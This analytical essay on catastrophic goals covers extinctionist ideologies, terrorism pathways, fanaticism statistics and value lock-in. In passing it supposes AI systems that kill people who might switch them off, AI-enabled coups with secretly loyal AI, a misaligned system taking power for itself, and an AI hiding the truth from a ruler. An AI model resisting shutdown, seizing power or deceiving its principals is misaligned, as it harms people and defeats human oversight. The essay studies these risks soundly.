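A broader division sorts harm of any origin into three kinds. Agential harm is what somebody causes on purpose. Incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing something else. Natural harm, such as an asteroid impact, happens without any agent.

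Torres similarly divides existential risks by origin: nature; the accidental by-products of industrial civilisation, such as climate change; and the misuse or abuse of technologies that can also do good. The two classifications don't match exactly, and the word "agential" can mislead because Torres's "agential risks" include errors. A laboratory accident that starts a pandemic is therefore an agential risk but an incidental harm. Torres isn't fully consistent, and puts an accident at a particle collider among the by-products of civilisation, though the two accidents are alike with respect to intention.

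Goals play no part in natural harm until people can prevent it. If a government can deflect asteroids but cancels the programme to save money, deaths from a later impact that it could have prevented are partly incidental rather than purely natural.

An actor can want harm for its own sake, as a sadist does, use it as a means, or cause it as a side effect. The negative utilitarian uses death as a means, as does a machine that kills people because they might switch it off. A machine that starves everyone by covering all the farmland with computers causes their deaths as a side effect. Agential harm includes the first two categories, because in both the actor sets out to bring about the deaths. Buhler's definition includes only the first. It also helps to ask whether the actor intended the outcome, rather than whether the actor thought of it as harm, because hardly any tyrant or zealot would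 admit to intending harm, though many intend the outcome their victims fear.

Chin rates attacks with weapons of mass destruction as intentional and first-order, and environmental damage from AI's energy use as unintentional and first-order. War resulting from a race to develop AI is unintentional and second-order, even though the countries are racing on purpose, because the rating concerns the harm rather than the race. Chin leaves intent variable for a sudden takeover by an AI system because the system only has to be competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan.

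No risk in Chin's set is both intentional and second-order, because Chin defines second-order risks as unintended consequences of an earlier effect. The measure of directness therefore depends partly on intent. But a cult that provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other intends the indirect result. This is the aim of apocalyptic war in Torres's work, and a scheme that kept intent and directness fully separate could classify it as an intentional second-order risk.

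### The six test goals again

The table applies these schemes to the six goals from the previous section. Most entries are interpretations, since the schemes' creators didn't classify these goals. The table also applies Chin's dimensions to some goals that don't involve AI. It omits Turchin's colours because they depend on what an actor already possesses, which can't be determined from the wording of a goal.

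| Goal | Torres, 2016: type of agent, and the button | Torres, 2023: aim | Buhler: harm valued for its own sake | Kind of harm to humanity | Chin: intent and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End humanity to stop suffering | Negative utilitarian; would press | Extinction | No, death is a means | Agential | Intentional, first-order |
| Enforce one creed for ever | Religious group or state; would not press | None of the four | No, unless the creed prizes punishment itself | Agential | Intentional, first-order |
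| Win a war at any cost | State; would not press | None of the four | No, unless it also loves conflict | Incidental | Unintentional, second-order |
| Cut crime | No type, or a state; would not press | None of the four | No; "quasi" if it wants criminals to suffer | Incidental | Unintentional, second-order |
| Lead the AI market | No type; would not press | None of the four | No | Incidental | Unintentional, order varies |
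| Maximise a score (an AI system) | Superintelligence, if capable enough; might press to raise the score | None of the four | No | Incidental, or agential if killing is a means | Intent varies, first-order |

None of the test goals clearly meets Buhler's definition, and only one matches any of Torres's four aims. Both schemes describe people who want something terrible, and most of the test goals belong to people who don't. Neither scheme should therefore be used as a general list of dangerous goals, though this doesn't mean discarding them. An analyst who looked only for Torres's four aims would miss the permanent creed, which is as direct a route to catastrophe as extinction.

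A single goal, such as winning a war, can involve both agential and incidental harm. The state kills enemy soldiers on purpose, which makes their deaths agential harm. If the war escalates and destroys civilisation, the harm to humanity as a whole is incidental. An analyst therefore has to specify who is harmed before choosing a label.

### Watching, preventing and assigning responsibility

To decide whom to watch, a security agency with limited staff needs both Torres's types of agent and some evidence that a person would act. Using motive alone would raise many false alarms, because it is easy to mistake a belief for a threat, as happened with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

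Prevention depends more on aims. A group that wants to start a war between other countries needs those countries to fight, so reliable communication between governments would frustrate it even if nobody identified its members. The same measure would do little against someone who wanted to cause extinction directly. Intent matters too, because a company that checks every customer can still cause a disaster through its own carelessness. Chin matches deliberate misuse with customer checks and stronger security, and accidents with better accountability and investigations.

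Responsibility is a separate question, because the people who most want a catastrophe may have little to do with the one that happens. Torres asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already occurred, and draws on Luke Kemp's "agents of doom", the powerful institutions that create most of the danger. Torres recommends combining this approach with the study of would-be destroyers. Critch and Tsimerman's term "omnicidal event" also covers events that no omnicidal person caused.

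The division into agential and incidental harm is too coarse for assigning blame, because it groups a company that couldn't have foreseen a disaster with one that foresaw it and carried on. A taxonomy based on accountability, which Chin cites, is better for this purpose. It has separate categories for diffused responsibility, harm that turns out bigger or worse than expected, wilful indifference, and deliberate use as a weapon by criminals or states. The AI company in the table could belong in any category that doesn't involve a weapon, depending on what its managers knew and how many other companies were doing the same thing.

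## Goals of human extinction or the end of civilisation

Most people who have wanted humanity or civilisation to end have given one of three reasons: to stop suffering, to save other species, or to fulfil a prophecy. A few have simply hated humanity. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) name the first three as the most plausible ideologies for a group that wanted to destroy humanity. They concentrate on ideologies because an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group's members need a shared reason.

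Many peaceful people accept the premises of these ideologies but disagree with the violent few about a particular step in the argument. That step differs between ideologies.

### Ending suffering

The argument from suffering has five steps:

1. Suffering is bad, and no amount of happiness can make up for it.
2. The best world is therefore the one with the least suffering.
3. As long as people exist, some of them will suffer.
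4. A world without people would therefore be better than any world with them.
5. Somebody should bring that world about, by force if necessary.

The first two steps are strong negative utilitarianism, which counts suffering and ignores happiness. Suppose that 10 billion people each have 90 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering in their lives. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness and gets 800 billion, while a strong negative utilitarian gets −100 billion. An empty world scores 0 on either view, so the classical utilitarian considers it much worse and the strong negative utilitarian considers it better. The strong negative utilitarian would prefer the empty world even if each person's only suffering were a single headache. People who give suffering extra weight but still count happiness would prefer the empty world in this example only if they gave a unit of suffering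 more than nine times the weight of a unit of happiness.

Efilism, whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, is an online movement that applies the argument to every creature that can suffer. Human extinction alone wouldn't satisfy an efilist, because wild animals would go on suffering without us. Other people who care about suffering see this as a reason to keep humanity alive, since no other species could try to help them.

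Almost everyone who reaches step 4 stops there. Anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to have children, often argue that nobody can consent to being born. But living people haven't consented to being killed either, so an anti-natalist who takes consent seriously has to reject step 5. The fear that a failed attempt would leave injured survivors is a weaker safeguard, because someone who imagines vast suffering over millions of future years might accept a high risk of failure.

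As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any non-state group or individual explicitly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. The nearest case came on 17 May 2025, when a bomb exploded at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal authorities say that Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set it off, killing himself and injuring four people (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The clinic was closed and no embryos were damaged, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

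The Justice Department attributes the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it defines as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI took his writings to mean that having children only exposes more people to future suffering and death.

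The department's definition merges anti-natalism, which opposes new births, with pro-mortalism, which holds that death is better than going on living. Only pro-mortalism gives anyone a reason to kill people who already exist. The choice of a fertility clinic fits anti-natalism better, but destroying one clinic could not have noticeably reduced births, let alone ended humanity. The attack therefore shows that someone was willing to kill himself and endanger others for these beliefs, but not that he had a plan for extinction.

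Prosecutors also charged Daniel Park, whom they accused of supplying Bartkus with materials. Park later died in federal custody, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so his case never went to a jury.

### Saving other species

Torres describes how the environmental argument could lead a radical to violence, without presenting it as sound. If one species of cockroach had wiped out half the world's wild vertebrates in 40 years and started a mass extinction, we would exterminate it. Humanity has done exactly this, the argument goes, so humanity should be exterminated too.

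Torres takes the figure behind this argument, a 52 per cent fall between 1970 and 2010, from the conservation organisation WWF. It is the average decline across monitored animal populations, not a fall in the total number of wild animals. A smaller figure wouldn't defeat the argument. Its bigger weakness is that people, unlike cockroaches, can change how they farm, fish and produce energy, so killing them isn't the only way to protect other species. Biocentrism also gives humans the same intrinsic value as other creatures, which makes it an odd basis for wiping humans out.

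Most radical environmentalists campaign only for people to live differently or have fewer children, but the Gaia Liberation Front calls for humankind to be removed from the planet. Its manifesto describes humans as an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer", Kallenborn and Ackerman report. It is unclear how serious the manifesto is. Its subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", is also the title of Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire, which recommends that the poor sell their children as food. The text appears on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, a group that specialises in provocative stunts. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention no attack by the Gaia Liberation Front.

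The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, by contrast, rejects force, which makes it harmless. If 99.9 per cent of the world's 8 billion people agreed to have no children, the remaining 8 million could still continue the species. The movement's goal belongs to order 0, but the only method its supporters accept has almost no chance of achieving it.

RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to replace humanity rather than end it. Its members hoped to kill everyone else and repopulate the Earth as environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of Kallenborn and Ackerman's paper. Police arrested the two founders in 1972, before the group had harmed anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group with this aim needs the planet to stay habitable,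 so it would avoid some catastrophes that a true extinctionist would welcome. But if RISE had killed everyone else, humanity might well have gone extinct anyway, because the group was so small.

Other environmentalists have wanted something short of extinction. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die, which would be an atrocity but would leave billions alive. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in September 2010. According to Torres, Lee wanted people to stop having children and demanded programmes on how to "reverse human civilization". He used force against the hostages, but his demands show that he hoped to persuade everyone else through television.

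Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation but not the human species. He argued that the technological system was destroying nature and human freedom, that nobody could reform it, and that a revolution should remove the economic and technological basis of modern society. Many critics of technology agree with much of what he said about the harm, but they usually don't accept that reform is impossible, and they try to regulate technology or live with less of it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people before the FBI arrested him in 1996. According to Torres, he never expected the bombings to bring the system down. He also wrote that the revolution might be gradual and non-violent. Even a peaceful revolution would be extremely dangerous, because billions of people depend on industrial farming and transport for their food.

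Torres predicted in 2016 that violence by radical environmentalists would grow over the coming decades as the environment deteriorated. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, but FBI officials did not mention environmental extremists when they told Congress about the main domestic threats in 2026.

### Fulfilling a prophecy

Believers in an apocalypse think that the world is corrupt and must be destroyed before a better one replaces it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this "cathartic utopianism" and divide its followers into two groups. Passive believers prepare themselves and wait for God or some other outside force to destroy the world, while activists think they have to start the destruction themselves. Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an activist group.

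Passive belief is very common. Torres cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 41 per cent of Americans said in 2010 that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In 2012, 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan and 68 per cent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to return in their lifetime. Hundreds of millions of people have expected the present world to end within decades, and hardly any of them have tried to hasten it. Most would consider it presumptuous to try, because they believe God decides the timing.

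It is harder to explain why some believers turn to violence. Torres draws on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who finds that people are more likely to see a real crisis as part of a cosmic struggle when it threatens their basic identity and dignity, when they find the thought of losing unbearable, and when they see no ordinary way to win. These conditions could help to identify communities under strain, but they describe how people come to think in apocalyptic terms, not why some become violent. Many persecuted minorities have met all three conditions and remained peaceful.

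Torres found no notable group, even among violent or self-destructive ones, that wanted everyone to die, including its own members. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that believed the Earth was about to be "recycled", killed themselves to escape the destruction. They did not try to cause it. Apocalyptic activists generally expect a chosen few to survive or pass into another form of existence, so their goals are closer to a terrible war or a collapse than to extinction, although a group that started such a war couldn't control its outcome.

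### Hating people in general

Hatred can lead a person to want human extinction with much less argument. Someone suffers a humiliation or an injustice, blames the people responsible, then blames everyone, and concludes that everyone deserves to die. Most angry people never go beyond blaming those responsible. They want revenge on a bully, an employer or a former partner, and they still have friends or relatives they want to protect.

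Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. If only one person in 100 million wanted this, that would still be 80 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman take some comfort from the difficulty of acting alone. Someone who hates everyone would also make a poor recruit, since they would have to trust people they wanted to kill.

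The internet makes this less reassuring. Ding and colleagues reported that Bartkus and Park met on fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. Two people in the same town are unlikely to share such unusual beliefs, but a forum can connect people who do from anywhere in the world. Still, two people are far from being an organisation with the skill and money to threaten humanity.

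### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025, the FBI created a category for violence by people who hate society, according to the journalist Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists*. In Senate testimony on the 2027 budget, the bureau's director, Kash Patel, defined nihilistic violent extremism as the threat or use of violence for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". He ranked nihilistic and anarchist extremists as the greatest domestic extremist threat.

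In September 2025 Patel told senators that the FBI had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them involved nihilistic extremism (Phillips, 2025, *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). The deputy director, Christopher Raia, gave a more precise figure at the House Homeland Security Committee's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing on 18 November 2026. He said that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism and that cases had risen by about 85 per cent during the year, according to a news agency report (IANS, 2026, *US*). If both numbers refer to the same count, there were roughly 800 cases at the start of 2026.

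These are investigations, not attacks or convictions. Some of the growth may come from more violence, but the FBI has also set up a unit to find such cases, and agents can now use a label that didn't exist two years earlier. The published totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

They also reveal little about how many people want civilisation to end. When a congressman asked Raia at the hearing to name three domestic terrorist organisations, he began with 764, according to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Faces Losing His Third FBI Deputy*. Members of this online network, many of them minors, befriend vulnerable children, then blackmail them into harming themselves or producing sexual images. Cengiz, in *Frontline Watch*, notes the influence of accelerationism, the idea that violence should speed up the collapse of society, but concludes that members seem to want status within the group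 more than to advance any doctrine.

Klippenstein objects to calling this terrorism, because terrorism normally has a political motive and many of the suspects are children, some of whom the network first abused. He reports that the FBI is investigating at least 350 members of 764 in the United States. The label matters when estimating existential risk, because a teenager who hurts other children to impress an online group may not want civilisation to fall. Even a sincere wish for American society to collapse is not the same as wanting a permanent global collapse.

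### The "need for chaos"

Far more people endorse destruction in surveys than come to the FBI's attention. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study the "need for chaos", a desire to tear down the existing order. They associate it with people who want status and feel society has denied it to them, which resembles Cengiz's account of 764.

The three researchers measure this need by asking people how far they agree with a series of statements. In a paper they circulated in 2018, 24 per cent agreed with "I think society should be burned to the ground". Forty per cent agreed with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions, and the same share agreed that the problems of social institutions were beyond repair and that "we need to tear them down and start over". Another statement, about fantasising that a natural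 disaster kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again, is closer to the aims of RISE.

None of these statements is about whether everyone should die. Someone who wants to tear down institutions and start over expects people to be there afterwards, and may want little more than a new constitution or the end of a hated party. "Burned to the ground" is also a common figure of speech. Respondents can agree with a statement without having to act on it, and some people in any survey answer carelessly or choose a shocking answer for fun. The researchers designed the scale mainly to help explain why people share hostile political rumours, and passing anger may be enough to make someone do that.

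Far more people give such answers than appear to act on them. If 24 per cent of American adults agreed that society should be burned to the ground, that would be about 60 million people, or roughly 40,000 for every case of nihilistic extremism that the FBI had open in November 2026. The surveys may still matter, because a large number of people who would watch institutions fail without regret could make it easier for a committed minority to attack them, though the percentages alone can't establish this.

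### Whether a terrorist group could succeed

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask what a group with such goals could do. They worked from known examples and the requirements of different kinds of attack, but didn't search systematically for groups that had both the motive and the capability to destroy humanity. Ackerman later called the paper "largely a thought experiment" in an interview with Stone (*Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, 2023).

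They describe three ways terrorism could lead to existential catastrophe. In an existential attack, terrorists try to cause the catastrophe themselves, either directly or by provoking others, such as nuclear-armed states. In a spoiler attack, they prevent a protective measure from working. For example, they might sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid, which could then wipe out humanity even if the sabotage itself killed no one. Systemic harm is the unintended result of ordinary terrorism. A large attack might lead a government to ban research that it later needs against a pandemic, to spend money on counter-terrorism instead of other dangers, or to respond so harshly that society becomes unstable.

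Risk assessments usually multiply the likelihood of an event by its consequences. Kallenborn and Ackerman leave out the consequences, which are as bad as they can be on every pathway. They compare the pathways by the motive and capability that each requires and by how much each depends on circumstances. Their discussion supports roughly these ratings:

| Pathway | Must the attackers want a catastrophe? | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
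|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Yes | Extraordinary | High if it relies on provoking others, otherwise lower |
| Spoiler attack | Not always | Often modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | Low to high | High |

The last two columns show why the overall danger is small. Attacks that could succeed at almost any time would require abilities far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support, while attacks that an ordinary group could manage would cause a catastrophe only in rare circumstances. For example, sabotaging an asteroid mission would cause an existential catastrophe only if a large asteroid were already approaching and there were no time to launch a replacement.

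Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the chance that terrorists will cause an existential catastrophe as "extremely low", at least for now. They give no number, and they acknowledge that the evidence is poor, because nobody would be left to study a successful attack and failed attempts may differ from one that would succeed. Their estimate of terrorists' capability is likely to become outdated sooner than the rest of their assessment. They expect that AI and other new technologies could considerably lower the barriers to such an attack, and in 2023 Ackerman couldn't say whether an AI capable of destroying humanity would exist in five years, in fifty, or never.

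The pathways also mean that even a complete list of people who want humanity to end would leave out some actors who might be dangerous. For example, a nationalist group might wreck peace talks between two nuclear powers because it hated the terms, without wanting the war that followed.

Kallenborn and Ackerman nevertheless recommend that governments watch for existential motives, including in apocalyptic organisations that have never used violence. They recognise that such monitoring could conflict with freedom of religion and speech. They also worry that a government could use the threat of human extinction to justify torture or even genocide, whether or not it believed the threat was real.

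## Goals of permanent rule and unchangeable values

A government might remove every limit on its own power to stop terrorists from wiping out humanity, and it might succeed in stopping them. If nobody could ever replace that government or correct its mistakes, the result could still be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived. People who want to be obeyed forever also have good reason to keep their subjects alive.

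This outcome is a form of value lock-in, though definitions of lock-in vary. *What is lock-in?* collects several, including a broad one on which a property of the world, such as the extinction of the dodo, is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a narrower definition based on Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If AGI runs the singleton and its values don't change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that began on Earth. Riedel's definition fits a world dictatorship but excludes a world of several permanent regimes, each too well defended for the others to overthrow.

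### Four steps to permanent rule

Anyone who wants a permanent order has to gain power, remove rivals, prevent changes of mind and survive succession. Permanence is far more demanding than a long reign. If a regime has the same chance h of falling each year, then

P(lasts T years) = (1 − h)^T

A regime with a 1 per cent annual chance of falling has even odds of lasting 69 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to cut the annual risk to about 1 in 9,500. Fixing only some of its weaknesses isn't enough. Suppose a regime faces an annual risk of 2 per cent from succession crises, 1 per cent from revolt and 1 per cent from foreign defeat. It has even odds of lasting about 17 years, and a technology that completely prevented revolt and foreign defeat would extend this only to about 34 years.

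Many coup attempts fail at the start because the people needed to carry them out refuse. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. They also worry that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, or that a small group could gain sole access to the AI capabilities that make a coup possible. The remedies they propose include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of access.

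In an online discussion of the report, one commenter pointed out that a leader who replaced soldiers with machines would have to trust AI to seize power on their behalf and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, and the values that became permanent might not be the leader's even though the coup had succeeded.

Foreign armies have often removed regimes that citizens could not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) notes that invasions ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes, and that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical governments. Advanced AI might give one state a large enough advantage to defeat all its rivals. It might equally favour defence, as nuclear weapons already do for North Korea, which has an economy of about $30 billion yet deters far richer countries.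 In that case nobody could conquer the world, but nobody could remove an existing tyranny either. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that transformative AI would leave several competing powers.

A permanent regime in one part of the world might not be an existential catastrophe. If it controlled 1 per cent of the resources available to humanity's descendants and made that share worthless, the future would lose 1 per cent of its value, far below either of Greaves's thresholds. Althaus and colleagues are more worried, because a fanatical regime might use even a small share to create enormous suffering. They support this concern with a survey on eternal punishment.

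Regimes have also ended because people changed their minds, including their leaders. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe around 1989, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun liberalising reforms in the Soviet Union. AI could make dissent easier to find through surveillance, and less common through censorship and propaganda. It could also keep rulers from changing their own minds. Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of torture and executions. If he learned that his beliefs were false, his life would lose its meaning. An AI that served his wishes might therefore hide the truth from him and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

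This is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which assumes that new knowledge should change a person's values. A believer in an infallible revelation rejects that assumption and may wish to become more devout rather than more open-minded. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some fanatics might still accept such a process if they were sure that more knowledge would vindicate them.

Death has been the most reliable obstacle to permanent rule. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and China's later leaders replaced Mao's revolutionary programme with much more pragmatic policies. North Korea has managed succession better, passing power from father to son twice, but each transfer depended on an heir who wanted to continue the regime. The problem could be postponed by life extension or by whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of the ruler's brain on a computer.

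*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes a solution that doesn't require the ruler to survive. Computers can store many copies of a detailed description of someone's values and compare the copies to correct errors. AI systems that don't age could then run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or longer. On this account, AI could weaken all four obstacles at once, which matters because of the arithmetic above.

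Nobody has tested any of this, and even people who take it seriously have doubts. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied mainly on Riedel's informal notes, and *AGI and Lock-in* later made the case in more detail. But that case is about what would be technically possible, and the probability that someone will attempt lock-in depends on what people want.

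### The three parts of ideological fanaticism

Many dictators would be content to die in office, but a fanatic is more likely to want his order to outlast him, because he is serving a cause. According to Althaus and colleagues, the three parts of ideological fanaticism reinforce each other. Absolute certainty, usually based on a book, leader or party that supposedly can't be wrong, strengthens the division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". A war against evil then seems to justify any means, including brutal violence.

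They argue that the most dangerous form needs high levels of all three, because each removes a different safeguard. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probable could still change his mind. Someone who is certain but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm. Hatred without a willingness to use violence may never lead to action. Strong moral conviction alone is not enough. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

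Certainty, hatred of an enemy and a taste for violence describe people who commit massacres better than they describe everyone who might cause lock-in. A council of kind officials who are certain that they have found the right way to live could use AI to make it permanent without hurting anyone. If they are wrong, they could still destroy most of the value of the future, even though they hate no one and have no taste for violence. Once technology makes force unnecessary, certainty alone may be enough to lead to permanent rule.

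Fanatics may also be worse than they expect at keeping their values fixed. In what Althaus and colleagues call purity spirals, members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions, as happened during the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. The official doctrine can change greatly while everyone still insists it is eternal. AI might remove this weakness too, by preserving the original text and enforcing one reading of it.

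### Values before regimes

Earlier work on these dangers mostly studied political systems, especially totalitarianism, in which a single authority controls almost all of public and private life. Althaus and colleagues study values instead, for two reasons. First, they think fanaticism is more often a cause of totalitarianism than a result. Hitler set out his racial theories and his case for violence in 1925, years before he took office, and Lenin and Mao were also committed to violent revolution before they ruled. Second, they expect AI to give people the power to do harm without controlling a state, so one fanatic with a superintelligent machine could be dangerous even if no government were totalitarian.

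The historical argument is weaker than the one about AI. Hitler's beliefs led to very few deaths until he controlled a government, so even if values come first, institutions determine how much damage those values do. North and South Korea had largely the same culture until the middle of the twentieth century and then diverged enormously, which many people see as evidence that institutions are important. Althaus and colleagues reply that Kim Il Sung's ideology helped create the North's institutions. That seems right, but the Soviet occupation that brought Kim to power also played a large part.

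People with fanatical values are also hard to count. Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, about 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, could reasonably be called ideological fanatics. They say they use support for ideological violence as the best available proxy, but some of their evidence doesn't measure it. For example, they cite the roughly 50 million American adults who agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over all areas of American society, a statement that doesn't mention violence. Whatever the true number, fanatics control few governments. Althaus and colleagues list only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together these have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output.

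### The atrocity data

To show how much harm fanaticism has done, Althaus and colleagues compiled a list of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, mostly through intentional violence. They consider fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

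| Category | Deaths (millions) | Out of (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worst events | 181 | 266 | 68% |
| Fanatical actors | 174 | 253 | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 | 253 | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 | 253 | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 | 253 | 30% |
| Fanatical actors in totalitarian regimes | 138 | 174 | 79% |

The 68 and 69 per cent figures are easy to confuse. The 68 per cent is the share of deaths across all 116 events that occurred in just a few of them, whatever the cause. The 69 per cent is the share of deaths that Althaus and colleagues attribute to fanatical actors, counting only events that killed more than 500,000 people. About 39 million deaths fall into neither the fanatical nor the non-fanatical category.

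None of this overturns the main result. The fanatical share of all 266 million deaths would be about 65 per cent if fanatics caused none of the 13 million deaths in the smaller events, and about 85 per cent if they caused all of those deaths and all of the 39 million.

The classifications are a greater source of uncertainty. Althaus and colleagues are not historians, and they say they are unsure about many of the classifications. They also claim only that fanaticism was at least among the handful of most important causes of the eight events. But the 69 per cent figure depends on assigning each actor's whole death toll to one side or the other, as if there had been only one cause.

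The count also depends on how events are grouped and ranked. The list splits the Second World War into three entries, and adjusting death tolls for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight fanatical events to seven. Althaus and colleagues respond that even if the Second World War were a single entry, four clear cases would still account for most of the deaths: that war, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war in nineteenth-century China. They put the four's combined toll at more than 100 million. A toll of 100 million is more than half the deaths in the ten worst events, but only 38 per cent of all 266 million.

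The most obvious objection concerns the treatment of famine. The data include the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They exclude famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine after Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million. Althaus and colleagues argue that deliberate killing reveals what people want for its own sake, and that these desires will matter more as technology gives people more control over events.

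Adding the excluded famines, with Mao's counted as fanatical and the Indian ones as non-fanatical, would lower the fanatical share slightly, to about 66 per cent. Counting none of them as fanatical would lower it to about 56 per cent. The rule about intent is also applied unevenly, because the figures for the Taiping Rebellion include deaths from disease and hunger, and direct violence caused only about half of the rebellion's deaths. Removing 10 million Taiping deaths would still leave the share at about 67 per cent.

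The Great Leap Forward may be one of the most relevant historical cases for studying lock-in. Nobody seems to have intended the famine. It happened because the government was certain of false theories about farming, and contradicting them was very dangerous. A regime that could never change its mind might repeat that kind of mistake indefinitely, even without hatred.

Like Althaus and Baumann's list of dictators, the data omit people with the same traits who did little harm, so they can't show how much fanaticism raises the chance of an atrocity. If up to a billion people alive today are fanatics, nearly all of them have done little harm and are missing from the data. Death tolls are also a poor guide to how permanent a regime is. Althaus and colleagues attribute "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to North Korea, yet its regime has outlasted those of Hitler, Mao and Pol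 Pot.

### Liberal states and longtermists

According to the same data, democracies caused less than 3 per cent of the deaths. Critics think this figure understates the responsibility of liberal states. In Indonesia in 1965–66, anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments. If a data set assigns deaths only to the regime that did the killing, a democracy can help cause a massacre abroad without adding to its own total.

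In an online discussion, one co-author of the essay replied that the United States bears substantial responsibility for such crimes, but that fanatical anti-communism drove them and liberal principles condemn them. Communists defend their ideology in much the same way when they say that Stalin betrayed it. The co-author's better argument is that the American officials involved had to hide their actions from the public, and a free press, courts and elections later helped to expose them, whereas Leninist parties set out to abolish such checks. This supports the view that liberal states are better at discovering their mistakes, but it doesn't justify recording every crime of a communist state as a product of its ideology and every crime of a liberal state as a lapse.

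Another charge is that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority, could make almost any act seem justified today if trillions of future lives are at stake. Many people who study existential risk hold this view. Althaus and colleagues concede part of the charge, writing that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many longtermists, "may even run the risk of becoming fanatical itself". They also think that almost any ideology can develop a fanatical form, and that moral goals tend to be harder to satisfy than selfish ones, since an egoist would have little use for the resources of distant galaxies.

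As a safeguard, they promote classical liberalism rather than their own moral views, because its rules let people who disagree live together. They also reject the idea that fanatics must lose all power at any cost, since such absolutism could itself start a conflict. These limits are sensible, but people can abandon them under pressure. A longtermist who is certain of the right values and sees a brief chance to make them permanent will be tempted to take it, as any other believer would.

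### Values that prevail and values that nobody can change

Almost everyone wants some of their values to prevail. A campaigner against slavery hopes that every country will ban it and that none will ever bring it back. The campaigner can hold this hope while relying on each generation to see that slavery is wrong. The hope becomes a desire for lock-in when the campaigner wants to take away later generations' ability to decide otherwise.

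Most constitutions fall between these two positions. They make some rules harder to change than ordinary laws, but they usually include a procedure for amending them. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another amendment in 1933. Some constitutions declare certain clauses unamendable, but even these clauses depend on courts and citizens continuing to respect them, and a revolution or a new constitution can replace them. An AI system that enforced a clause whatever anyone later thought would remove that dependence on continued respect.

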